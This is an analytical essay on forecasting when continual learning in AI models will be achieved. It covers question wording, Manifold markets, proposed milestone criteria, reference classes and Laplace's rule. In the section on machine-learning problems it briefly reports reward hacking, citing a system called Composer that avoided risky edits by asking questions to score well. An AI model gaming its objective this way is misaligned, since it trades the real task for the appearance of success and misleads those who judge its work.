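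The last hard case is a lab that keeps a working method secret. The method milestone requires a demonstration that outsiders can examine, so a secret method does not count until the lab publishes it or someone else reveals it. The milestone may therefore come well after the invention. A forecaster could instead ask when a lab first had the method, but nobody could score that forecast until the evidence became public.

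Even after a lab releases a method, outsiders could find it hard to detect. In October 2026 two Google researchers, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, published a method with scheduled "sleep" phases, in which a model stops taking input, writes what it has recently learned into fresh weights, and rehearses on examples it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a model trained this way learned new languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Another test, on mathematics, used a model with 8 billion weights, far below frontier scale. If Google put the method into its products, the products' knowledge would change on a schedule that nobody outside the company could see. A question about the release milestone therefore needs to specify what evidence would show that the weights had changed.

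### Whether the mechanism matters

The skill-file case raises the main dispute over wording, which is whether a question should specify how the system learns or only how well it learns.

Zvi Mowshowitz, Dean Ball and Daniel Paleka think that context and written notes will be enough. Mowshowitz argued in February 2026 that labs release a better model every few months, so a company that trained its own lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat that training on each new model or stay one model behind. If it kept the lessons as notes, it could give them to the new model directly. Ball, who writes about AI policy, based his view on his own programming projects. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex task, it looked through his earlier work and recalled details such as a data-preparation step that had caused trouble two months before. He compared this to what a software engineer picks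 up over weeks or months on the job. Paleka, an AI researcher, proposed a simple system in which an agent writes all useful feedback into a file and moves any section that grows too long into a separate skill file. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, likewise expects that larger models will eventually give the same result as human learning without a special method.

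The opposing argument is that notes can tell a model new things without making it any better at thinking. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning from context mostly recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. It also gives the counterargument that such changes may be unnecessary, just as aeroplanes fly well without flapping their wings. *When Memories Get Good* imagines a future in which AI memory improves without any theoretical breakthrough, but concedes that real gains in intelligence would then come only with each new generation of models. In their Sequoia Capital interview, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed give a more general reason for updating the weights, which is that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

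If a model that had read nothing written after 1900 were given modern physics textbooks in its input, it could look up the equation for a transistor, but it would probably be much worse at designing one than a model trained on the same books. If the task were to follow a company's rules for expense claims, having those rules in its input might be enough.

The contrast between the office-rule tests and those of Qin and colleagues fits this distinction fairly well, but those tests covered at most a simulated month, and Ball's evidence comes from one person's projects. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that notes might be enough if a system regularly trained their contents into its weights, and that the main obstacles to this may be practical, such as the cost of updating the weights often or differently for each user. But it also suggests that AI may need a more basic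 change, because today's models have a sharp boundary between short-term and long-term learning that brains do not.

If notes are enough, labs could reach the human-level milestone by steadily improving existing products, without anyone reaching the method milestone first. They would also have less reason to release models whose weights keep changing. If notes are not enough, labs can't reach the human-level milestone until they have a working method, and they have a strong reason to release that method.

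Suppose a forecaster is considering a particular deadline and uses these invented figures:

| | Human-level milestone by the deadline | Release milestone by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| If notes are enough | 60% | 30% |
| If notes are not enough | 20% | 50% |

If she thinks there is a 50% chance that notes are enough, she should give both milestones a 40% chance. If she later becomes 80% sure that notes are enough, the human-level milestone rises to 52% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and the release milestone falls to 34%. A single question about whether continual learning is "solved" would hide the fact that the two forecasts moved in opposite directions.

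### How traders worded the question on Manifold

The prediction market site Manifold, where people bet play money, has a question close to the release milestone: *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* It uses LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, to decide which models count as leading. When the market opened, it required only that the model be in the top ten, that users have access to the feature, and that the model store new information in "learned parameters, not context injection", so saved conversations and retrieved documents don't count.

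In January 2026, Google was already letting customers train add-ons for its Gemini 2.5 models. The market's creator, Samuel Knoche, didn't think this should count, but wasn't sure about a feature that trained a new add-on every day on the user's recent conversations. When Knoche asked the traders, one replied that "online learning" implies learning automatically in the background. Another pointed out that nobody could use the customised Gemini models on LMArena.

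Knoche then made three changes:

- The version that learns doesn't have to be the one on LMArena, as long as the public can use it.
- The weights must update "automatically during or after user sessions", without manually started training or a slower schedule such as weekly batches.
- Learning must accumulate, so training a fresh add-on for each session and discarding the last one does not count.

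The first change made it easier for the question to resolve YES, and the other two made it harder. People who had bet in December now had bets on a somewhat different event.

Some gaps remain. An automatic nightly update, such as a sleep phase, could count as either learning "after user sessions" or a slower schedule. The conditions also set no minimum for how much the model learns and no limit on how much it forgets. The market could therefore settle as YES if a leading chatbot stored little more than each user's name and job in a small add-on, even though nobody would call continual learning solved.

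The prices come from different months:

| Question on Manifold | Deadline | Date of price | Chance | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based online learning, three conditions | before 2028 | 6 December 2025 | 38% | 3 |
| The same | before 2028 | 14 December 2025 | 36% | 3 |
| Weight-based online learning, five conditions | before 2028 | May 2026 | 57% | 12 |
| Weight-based online learning, five conditions | before 2027, going by the title | March 2026 | 25% | 3 |
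| Major breakthrough in continual learning | before 2027 | 16 September 2025 | 37% | 12 |
| The same | before 2027 | October 2025 | 40% | 12 |

Manifold's rise from 38% in December to 57% in May is weak evidence that confidence grew, even though two of the January changes made the question harder. One person with a strong opinion could have moved either price a long way. Only three people had traded by December, for a total of 315 mana. By May the total was about 18,000 mana, but at some point a single trader had offered to bet 10,000 on NO at 50%. The May price is also older than Google's announcement of its sleep method, so a forecaster should check Manifold for the current price.

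Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* is the version with the earlier deadline, but its criteria contain a mistake. Its title and closing date of 31 December point to the end of 2026, while the criteria give the deadline as January 1, 2028. Someone seems to have copied the criteria from the other market without changing the date. Read literally, the two markets are on the same question and should have the same price. This market's price of 25% suggests that traders went by the title, but whoever settles it could reasonably go by the criteria.

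If the title is right, the two prices imply about a 43% chance that the event happens during 2027, given that it hasn't happened by the end of 2026. That is the 32-point difference between the prices (57 minus 25) divided by the 75% chance that it hasn't happened by then. This would be a steep rise from 25% for the whole period up to the end of 2026. But the prices were two months apart and one came from three people, so the 43% should carry little weight.

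Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* is looser about the mechanism, since a model that learned better from its context could be enough. However, the advance must be "major and conceptual", experts must widely accept it, and the public must be able to use a model that has it. A small automatic add-on could therefore satisfy the weight-based question but not this one. The breakthrough market's price was 40% in October, compared with 25% five months later for weight-based learning by the same date. The higher price fits the looser wording, but traders in October also had more time left for a breakthrough to happen, over a year.

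The option "A significant advance in continual learning" in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* has the vaguest wording. The creator explained that a model should remember facts and skills over a long period "like a human" and avoid the glaring memory errors of the bots in the AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. When someone suggested using a benchmark to settle the question, another trader asked how high the scores would have to be. The published criteria don't include a number, so traders are largely betting on the creator's opinion.

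### A model question for each milestone

The following questions are meant to close these gaps. Their thresholds are judgement calls, and a forecaster can change them, but only before anyone makes a forecast.

All three use the same deadlines and judges. Forecasters give separate probabilities for the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035, and everything except the final ruling must happen by the deadline. The question names three judges at the start, who decide by majority within six months and publish their reasons. None of them may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. If LMArena closes, the judges choose the most similar ranking.

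**Method milestone.** *Will anyone publish a demonstration that a frontier-scale model has learned from at least 100 successive weight updates while keeping its old abilities?*

- **Model:** It has at least 200 billion weights, or a version of it was in LMArena's top 20 during the previous year.
- **Updates:** Each starts from the weights that the last one left. The lessons cover at least ten unrelated subjects and arrive over at least 30 days. The developer may replay old data, but all the updates together may use no more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training.
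- **Learning:** After the last update, with no notes or lessons in its input, the model scores at least 80% as high on the new material as the original model does with the relevant lesson in its input.
- **Permitted loss:** On at least ten unrelated benchmarks, which the researchers choose beforehand, the average score falls by no more than 2 percentage points and no single score by more than 5.
- **Evidence:** A public report gives the full results, and an outside group has either reproduced them or tested the model itself.

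The limit on computing power stops a lab from qualifying by retraining its model from scratch. The limit on loss is strict, since a fall from 81% to 79% over a hundred updates is a loss of about 0.025% per update, roughly a fiftieth of what O'Neill and colleagues measured in their small model. The size requirement may be easier to meet than it looks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models must suffer much less from forgetting than the small networks in older research, since labs could not otherwise train them in several very different stages.

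**Release milestone.** *Will a leading model that is open to the public learn from use through automatic, cumulative weight updates for at least 90 days?*

- **Model:** A version of it was in LMArena's top ten at some point in the six months before the 90 days began. Any paying customer in at least one large country can use the version that learns.
- **Updates:** The weights change at least once a day on average, and each update builds on the last. Shared weights and separate add-ons for users or companies both count. People may block an update for safety reasons, but they do not choose its data or start it.
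- **Learning:** An outside evaluator writes at least 200 questions about things that first came up in users' sessions during the 90 days. With notes, memory features and web search switched off, the updated model answers at least half correctly, while the version from the first day answers fewer than a tenth.
- **Permitted loss:** The same limits apply as for the method milestone, measured between the first day and the last.
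- **Evidence:** The developer's documentation states that the weights update from use, and the evaluator publishes the test results. The evaluator may draw the questions from company logs or from test accounts.

Ninety days is long enough for small losses to add up. Over a much longer period, a good system could fail only because the developer had replaced the underlying model. The learning requirement rules out the add-on that stores only a name and a job. It also rules out a system like Composer's if the training only improves general behavior and leaves nothing specific from users' sessions in the weights.

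**Human-level milestone.** *Will an AI learn at least eight out of ten office jobs over six months as well as newly hired people do?*

- **Trial:** Before it starts, the organisers choose ten different white-collar jobs and publish their plan. For each job, at least five companies take on both the AI and a qualified new employee, and give them the same materials, assignments and feedback.
- **Updates:** The AI may learn through its weights, notes or anything else, as often as it likes. Nobody may retrain or reprogram it by hand for a particular company during the six months.
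- **Learning:** In the last month, graders who don't know who did the work rate the AI's at least as highly as the typical new employee's. A fresh copy of the AI, without the six months of experience, scores at least 10 points lower on a 100-point scale.
- **Permitted loss:** When the AI repeats assignments from its first month, its average score is no more than 5 points lower than it was then. It makes serious mistakes no more often than the employees do.
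- **Evidence:** The organisers publish the results for all ten jobs, including the ones the AI failed.

The comparison with a fresh copy is the same idea as the gain score in *Continual Learning Bench*. The question could wrongly resolve NO if a fresh copy already did nearly perfect work, but that is unlikely in jobs that depend on a company's unwritten habits.

A trial like this would be expensive, and perhaps nobody would run it. The judges would then have to decide from other evidence, such as companies' own comparisons, whether the AI would more likely than not have passed. This makes the answer less objective, but otherwise forecasters would also have to predict whether someone would pay for the trial.

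## Choosing past research problems to compare with

A forecaster can compare continual learning with several kinds of past problem, because it is a machine-learning problem, an ambitious engineering project and a weakness that critics see in language models. Ryan Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1876 that everything belongs to many classes at once. Venn advised preferring a narrow class, because its members resemble the case more closely, but widening it when it contains too few cases to count.

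The choice of past problems affects the forecast more than the mathematics that follows it. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), used past research efforts to estimate when AI will be able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person. In a discussion of his method under *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one critic objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. A defender replied that the model's results depend mostly on the reference classes anyway, meaning the sets of past cases chosen for comparison.

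### What makes a reference class fair

The forecaster should choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 long-standing mathematical problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its AI agents about 4,000 problems and released no data on the ones they could not solve. Someone who counted only the published problems would find a success rate of 100%, when the true rate was about 9%. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one remedy, which is to fix a list of open problems in advance so that the unsolved ones are counted too.

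Each case also needs the same kind of starting event, because the choice of event can change the forecast a lot. If the first year of serious work on human-level AI had a 1 in 100 chance of success, Davidson's method gives a 12% chance of success by 2036 if we count failed years from 2000, and 8.9% if we count from 1956, when the field began. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, gives 0.22%. Davidson calls this figure misleading because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times.

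The forecaster also has to fix the test for success and the method of dating it. If the keeper of a public list of problems misses a solution and marks the problem as solved ten years after the solution was published, a forecaster who uses the date of the label change would get a duration ten years too long. If the keeper corrected many such labels at once, the forecaster would also see a burst of progress that never happened.

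Finally, the comparison has to include unsolved problems. If the couple with the unfinished kitchen had asked only the sixteen households whose builders finished within four months, they would have found that ten of the sixteen kitchens, or 63%, were ready within two months. Among all twenty households, the share was 50%. This bias is usually worse in research, where some problems stay open for generations and people talk more about the ones that were solved.

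### Fourteen machine-learning problems

The table below dates each problem from a well-known publication that set it out. A problem counts as solved when a published result first reached the target researchers were using, often human performance on a standard test.

| Problem | Named | First convincing solution | Years | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1949 | 2018 | 69 | Disputed |
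| Speech recognition | 1952 | 2017 | 65 | Solved for English telephone calls |
| Go | 1969 | 2016 | 47 | Solved |
| Protein structure prediction | 1973 | 2020 | 47 | Solved for most single proteins |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | none | 37 so far | Unsolved |
| Vanishing gradients | 1991 | 1997 | 6 | Solved, though some would say in 2015 |
| Large-scale image recognition | 2009 | 2015 | 6 | Solved on the standard test |
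| Ambiguous pronouns | 2011 | 2019 | 8 | Solved |
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | none | 13 so far | Unsolved |
| Sample-efficient reinforcement learning | 2016 | 2021 | 5 | Disputed |
| Reward hacking | 2016 | none | 10 so far | Unsolved |
| Long inputs | 2017 | 2024 | 7 | Disputed |
| Fabricated answers | 2018 | none | 8 so far | Unsolved |
| Multi-step reasoning | 2021 | 2024 | 3 | Solved |

The four oldest problems began as broad ambitions. Warren Weaver proposed translation by computer in a 1949 memorandum, and in 1952 Bell Labs described a machine that recognised spoken digits. Albert Zobrist published an early Go program in 1969. In 1973 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen set out the evidence that a protein's sequence of amino acids determines its shape, which implied that researchers could calculate the shape from the sequence.

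Go has the clearest ending, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. Protein structure prediction is nearly as clear. In the field's 2020 blind competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers informally treated a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's final shape but did not explain how the protein folds into it.

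Translation is a much less clear case. Microsoft researchers reported in 2018 that their system matched professional translators on Chinese news. Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk found that raters preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. Speech recognition had a similar dispute that ended sooner. Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had matched human transcribers of telephone conversations, with an error rate of 5.9%. IBM then found that more careful transcribers had an error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft's system reached in 2017.

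Most of the younger problems, such as vanishing gradients, started as a specific fault that someone described in a paper. When a network learns, the correction signal passes backwards through its layers or time steps and can shrink at each one, so the earliest parts hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this in his 1991 thesis. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a network design that preserves the signal over more than a thousand time steps. Networks with over a hundred layers became practical only in 2015, when Microsoft researchers added shortcuts that carry the signal past each group of layers.

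The starting event for image recognition was the 2009 publication of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In 2015 a Microsoft system made errors on 4.94% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 5.1% for a human. That human figure came mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 images himself. The pronoun problem comes from Hector Levesque, who proposed in 2011 that computers should have to work out what the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019 language models got about 90% right, close to the human score, although few researchers took this as proof that the models had common sense.

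Sample-efficient reinforcement learning means learning from about as little trial and error as a person needs. In 2016 Brenden Lake and colleagues noted that DeepMind's Atari-playing system had practised each game for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with had practised for two hours. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the human scores on average after two hours of play per game. That result covers only Atari games, so many researchers would call the general problem open. People also dispute whether the problem of long inputs is solved. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and left very long sequences for later work. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could find a stated fact among a million tokens, but finding a fact is easier than reasoning over everything in the input.

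Multi-step reasoning was solved fastest. In 2021, OpenAI researchers wrote that language models still struggled with school mathematics problems that take several steps. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems in a contest for the strongest American high-school students, while the company's previous model solved 12%.

Four problems remain. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many defences, but others have usually broken them soon afterwards. In 2018 one team got past seven of nine newly published defences. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as Composer did when it avoided risky edits by asking questions. Fabricated answers have become rarer but still occur. The calculations below leave out catastrophic forgetting because it is the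 problem being forecast. The 37 years of failure to solve it are separate evidence, and including them here would count them twice.

### How unsolved problems change the answer

Researchers have solved ten of the remaining thirteen problems. Those ten took 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 47, 47, 65 and 69 years, with a median of 7.5 years. Six took less than a decade. A forecaster who looked only at these ten would conclude that a new machine-learning problem has a 60% chance of being solved within ten years.

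The other three problems have been open for 8, 10 and 13 years, and nobody knows how much longer they will stay open. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can use these incomplete durations. It measures time from each problem's starting date. Each time a problem is solved, the method takes the problems that were open until then and multiplies the estimated share still unsolved by the fraction of them that remain open.

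Six of the thirteen problems had been solved by year 8, leaving seven (54%) unsolved. Three of those seven are still unsolved today, and they drop out of the calculation at their present ages because nothing is known about their later years. Of the remaining four, the next to be solved were two in year 47. That halves the unsolved share from 54% to 27%, taking it below half for the first time, so the median is now 47 years instead of 7.5.

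A change that large is a warning about the median. If reward hacking were not on the list, exactly half of the problems would have been solved by year 8, and the median would be 8 years. One case can shift the result by four decades because no solution came between years 8 and 47. The chance of success within ten years is steadier, so it is the better figure to carry forward:

| Treatment of the record | Share solved | Median years | Solved within ten years |
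|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems left out | 10 of 10 | 7.5 | 60% |
| Unsolved problems kept in | 10 of 13 | 47 | 46% |
| Disputed solutions also counted as unsolved | 7 of 13 | 47 | 31% |
| Image recognition dated from 1966, vanishing gradients solved in 2015 | 10 of 13 | 47 | 31% |
| Four more problems from a 2016 list added | 10 of 17 | 47 | 35% |

The third row is relevant to the method milestone. A result like EfficientZero's, which reached the target in one narrow setting, would not meet that milestone's strict conditions.

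The fourth row shows how the choice of start date can change a problem's duration. In 1966 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a summer project in which students would build much of a visual system, including object recognition. Counting from that project gives 49 years for image recognition instead of 6. Some of the gap between the quick problems and the slow ones therefore comes from how people date them. They tend to date old problems from when someone first proposed the goal, but recent ones from a benchmark. An experiment demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989, but researchers have tried to prevent it in large language models for only a few years.

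The table also breaks the rule about choosing cases in advance. Anyone who makes such a list in 2026 already knows the outcomes, and a problem from 2021 is more likely to come to mind if someone solved it by 2024. One check is to use a list written before the outcomes were known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems: reward hacking, harmful side effects, supervising work that is slow or expensive to check, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike the training data. Ten years later, none of them has an accepted general solution.

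If each of the five problems had a 46% chance of being solved by now, we would expect about two to have been solved. The chance of none being solved would be only about 5%, assuming the problems were independent. This is a good reason to prefer the last row, which includes all five and gives 35%. It doesn't prove that 46% is too high, because the problems are probably related and the paper chose ones that looked hard.

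Forgetting has been an open problem for 37 years, far longer than the quick problems lasted. Four problems in the table also stayed open for at least 37 years, and researchers solved all of them after a further 10, 10, 28 and 32 years. This is very weak evidence about forgetting, because old problems enter such lists mainly when a famous success ended them, and four cases would be too few even if the selection had been fair.

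### Mathematical conjectures before AI

Mathematics has the best records of how long research problems take to solve. A conjecture has a date, a precise statement and a clear ending, because a proof is either correct or not. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal, describes a list that the research group AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, before AI systems were proving notable conjectures. The group used the Kaplan–Meier method so that it could include conjectures that were still unsolved. On the curve fitted to the results, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years.

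On that curve, the hazard rate stays constant at about 1 in 170 a year, the figure Davidson uses. An open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being settled in the next ten years, however long it has been open. The contrast with machine learning is very large, but the record of conjectures has its own biases, and their net effect is unknown. Bergal notes that people may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, which makes the durations look too short. They may also remember conjectures because they were exceptionally hard, which makes the durations look too long.

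Conjectures may be a useful comparison because progress on a hard theoretical problem can depend on one idea that nobody can schedule, and preventing forgetting might need such an idea. However, a continual-learning method would count if it worked well enough on a large model, even if nobody could explain it or prove that it works, and researchers can run thousands of experiments to find one. A famous conjecture may also have had only a handful of people working on it seriously, while the largest AI companies have strong commercial reasons to solve continual learning. Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his four classes, even though they have the best data.

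The old rate may also no longer hold for mathematics itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that, a week before AI helped prove the hypothesis, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

### Ambitious engineering projects

Continual learning may be closer to a large engineering project, in which well-funded organisations work towards a definite goal. Such projects have had very different results. The United States set out in 1961 to land people on the Moon and did so eight years later. It passed the National Cancer Act in 1971 with hopes of a cure within years, but there is still no general cure. When these efforts began, scientists understood the physics of a Moon landing well but not the biology of cancer.

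Davidson lists 11 major technologies that scientific fields set out to develop and eventually achieved. They took a median of 75 years. He acknowledges that the list favours successes, so his conservative estimate is that such a project has a 25% chance of succeeding in its first 100 years. His optimistic estimate is 50% in the first 50 years. The two estimates imply chances of about 3% and 17% in the first ten years.

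Unlike the conjectures, this class takes funding and organised effort into account. Davidson considers it his most relevant class for human-level AI. It fits continual learning less well because the goal is much smaller. A research team can test a new way of updating weights within weeks, while the builders of a rocket or a power station may wait years for a full trial. The earlier partial successes suggest that the field is closer to the Moon programme in 1961 than to cancer research in 1971, though none involved hundreds of updates to a large model.

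Davidson checks rates taken from successful projects by applying them to everything else that people are trying to build. He supposes that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he puts the expected number to arrive within ten years at less than 0.5, so a rate that implied four or five would be too high. Forecasters who give continual learning a high chance should likewise ask whether they would give the same chance to the other open problems in AI.

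### Gaps that critics said language models could not close

The most favourable comparison is with earlier weaknesses of language models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they could not multiply reliably. The programmer Simon Willison has since reported a test in which a model got 167 of 169 multiplications right. In its written working, the model added 13-digit numbers column by column. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) observes that AI went from unreliable addition to settling major open questions in three years.

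Past weaknesses of language models, such as bad arithmetic, involve the same kind of system, the same companies and the same incentives as continual learning. No other class of past problems shares all three. These cases also show that a weakness can look fundamental shortly before it disappears. But people usually bring up a critic's prediction after it has failed, so a list of famous mistakes is as biased as a list of successful inventions. It leaves out weaknesses that have persisted, such as fabricated answers, which people have complained about for as long as bad arithmetic.

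A list written before the outcomes were known again gives a fairer picture. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which named ten limits of neural networks at the time. Language models have largely overcome three of them: trouble with nested structure, with inferences that go beyond the text, and with the use of background knowledge. Three others clearly remain, since the networks are still hard to interpret, their answers cannot be fully trusted, and they rely on the world staying largely stable, which is close to the problem of continual learning itself. The other four, such as the need for huge amounts of data and the confusion of cause with correlation, are arguable. Counting none or all of those four as overcome gives a range of 30% to 70% of the limits overcome in just under nine years.

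The main objection to this class is that labs closed most of these gaps with more data, larger models and more reinforcement learning, while still freezing the weights after release. They could therefore close them through work they were already doing. Continual learning through weight updates may require changing how models operate after release. If notes and long inputs are enough to reach the human-level milestone, that milestone fits this class much better than the method milestone does.

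### Picking a class to fit a conclusion

The ten-year chances in these classes range from about 3% to 70%, so a forecaster can pick a class that gives the date they want and still appear to be taking a neutral outside view. They can get a late date by calling continual learning an unsolved theoretical problem and citing the conjectures, or an early one by calling it the next gap to close.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) gives a notorious example of a reference class whose definition already contained the conclusion. Before the 2016 American election, an article placed Donald Trump among candidates who were good at attracting media attention but could never be president. No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was zero, and the article raised it to 3% because Trump was doing well in the polls.

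The same chapter recommends either the simplest reference class available or an average over many. It estimates the chance that Joe Biden, ten months into his term, would still be president in November 2024. The share of all presidential terms that were completed gives 84%. Leaving out presidents who had already left office by the same point in their terms gives 92%, and death rates for men of Biden's age give 85%. These answers are so close that the choice of class hardly matters. For continual learning the answers are far apart, so a forecaster should use several classes and publish the weight given to each.

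One reasonable set of weights looks like this, with the middle of the range wherever a class gave one:

| Class | Chance within ten years of being named | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems | 35% | 50% | 17.5 points |
| Gaps named by critics | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Ambitious engineering projects | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| Mathematical conjectures | 6% | 10% | 0.6 points |

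The total is about 30%. Machine-learning problems get half the weight because they match the method milestone best and include both quick successes and long-running failures. The gaps that critics identified are more recent, but their count is based on ten items and several debatable judgments.

A forecaster can also bias the result through the choice of weights. A sceptic who puts 50% on conjectures, 20% each on machine learning and engineering, and 10% on the critics' gaps gets 17%. An optimist who puts 50% on the gaps, 40% on machine learning and 5% on each of the others gets 40%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the range between single classes, and a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate. It helps to fix the weights before calculating the total, since otherwise it is tempting to adjust them until the answer looks right.

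Averaging reference classes cannot help if they all predate a major change in conditions. Beck gives the example of American inflation early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, so a forecast based on the record would have put the chance of exceeding it again between zero and about 20%. Inflation then surged, and Beck admits that he had stayed too close to the base rate. He would depart from a base rate if the underlying conditions had changed dramatically. When that is in doubt, he would keep it, because a base rate also reflects obstacles that nobody has thought to list.

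## Turning a record of failure into a probability

The 30% in the last section is the chance that researchers solve a problem within ten years of naming it. They named catastrophic forgetting 37 years ago and have not solved it, so a forecaster needs the chance that they will solve it in the next few years, given that they have failed so far. The simplest estimate uses only the number of failures.

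### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. According to John Norton, Laplace assumed 5,000 years of history and put the odds at more than 1.8 million to one in favor of another sunrise. The same reasoning works for forgetting if we replace each sunrise with a year in which nobody solved the problem.

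Laplace's rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The distance from the left end of a one-metre line to a randomly placed mark can represent this chance. Each year of research adds another random point to the line, and the year is a success if its point lands to the left of the mark.

If the first *n* years all fail, the mark is the leftmost of *n* + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same argument, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that *m* more failures follow the *n* we have already seen. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

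$$P = 1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If we count from McCloskey and Cohen's experiment in 1989, *n* is 37. The chance of a solution is then 1/39 (2.6%) within the next year and 5/43 (11.6%) within the next five years.

A forecaster could also argue that the relevant problem is the much newer one of forgetting in large language models, and start counting in 2020. OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, which by Davidson's account used more computing power than any earlier model. Counting from 2020 gives only six failures, and the chance for the next five years rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

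### The starting date and the length of a period

One of these answers is almost four times the other only because the starting dates differ. The rule uses only the number of failures, which depends on that date, and no other information about the problem. Starting in 2017, when DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, gives 33%. Starting in 2025, when Patel's essay made the problem famous, gives 71%, which is absurd, because an essay about a problem does not bring the solution that much closer.

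Davidson would start the count at a point before which failures are almost no evidence about the chances of success afterwards. Neither 1989 nor 2020 quite fits. Researchers in 1989 worked with tiny networks, so their failure is weak evidence about what a modern lab can do. But today's models forget for the same reason those networks did, so the early failures should carry some weight, and a count starting in 2020 would leave them out.

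A late starting date also exposes a flaw in Laplace's rule. Before any attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Few people who know how research goes would have accepted those figures in 1989. These high starting odds have little effect on the answer after 37 failures, but they still have a large effect after six. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, which ignores the fact that most buildings last much longer.

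The probability also depends on how long each trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten failed trials of a year each and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They disagree because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first trial, however long a trial is. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist would therefore have put the chance of an earthquake within a decade at 50%, and the second at 91%.

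The remedy is to make the periods shorter and shorter. If each year consists of *k* periods, the chance of success within *t* years after *T* years of failure is *kt*/(*kT* + *kt* + 1). As *k* grows, the 1 at the end stops mattering and *k* cancels out:

$$P = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula differently, but they have to assume one imaginary success to get a sensible answer when there have been no real ones. They warn that this makes the rule too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, which fairly describes the count from 2020.

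For forgetting, the continuous formula gives an 11.9% chance of a solution in the next five years when counting from 1989, and 45% when counting from 2020. The result no longer depends on the length of a period, but it still depends on the starting date. The chance reaches 50% when the future wait is as long as the past one, so the median date is 2063 for the early start and 2032 for the late one. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule is almost the same as the "Doomsday argument" of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If the present is a random moment in the time a problem stays unsolved, there is an even chance that more than half of that time has already passed.

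### Counting effort instead of years

People who disagree about the starting date are partly disagreeing about how much the early years should count. Davidson gives the example of a search for human-level AI that began in 5000 BC. He weights each year by how much technology advanced, so the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones. For forgetting, an obvious choice is to weight each year by how much research was done that year.

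The continuous formula still works if *T* and *t* stand for amounts of effort. Suppose yearly effort has long grown by a factor *G*, so that *G* = 1.2 means 20% growth. The total effort ever spent then grows by the same factor. If the total so far is *E*, it will be *E* × *G*<sup>T</sup> after *T* more years, and the new effort will be the difference between the two:

$$P = \frac{E\,G^{T}-E}{E\,G^{T}} = 1-G^{-T}$$

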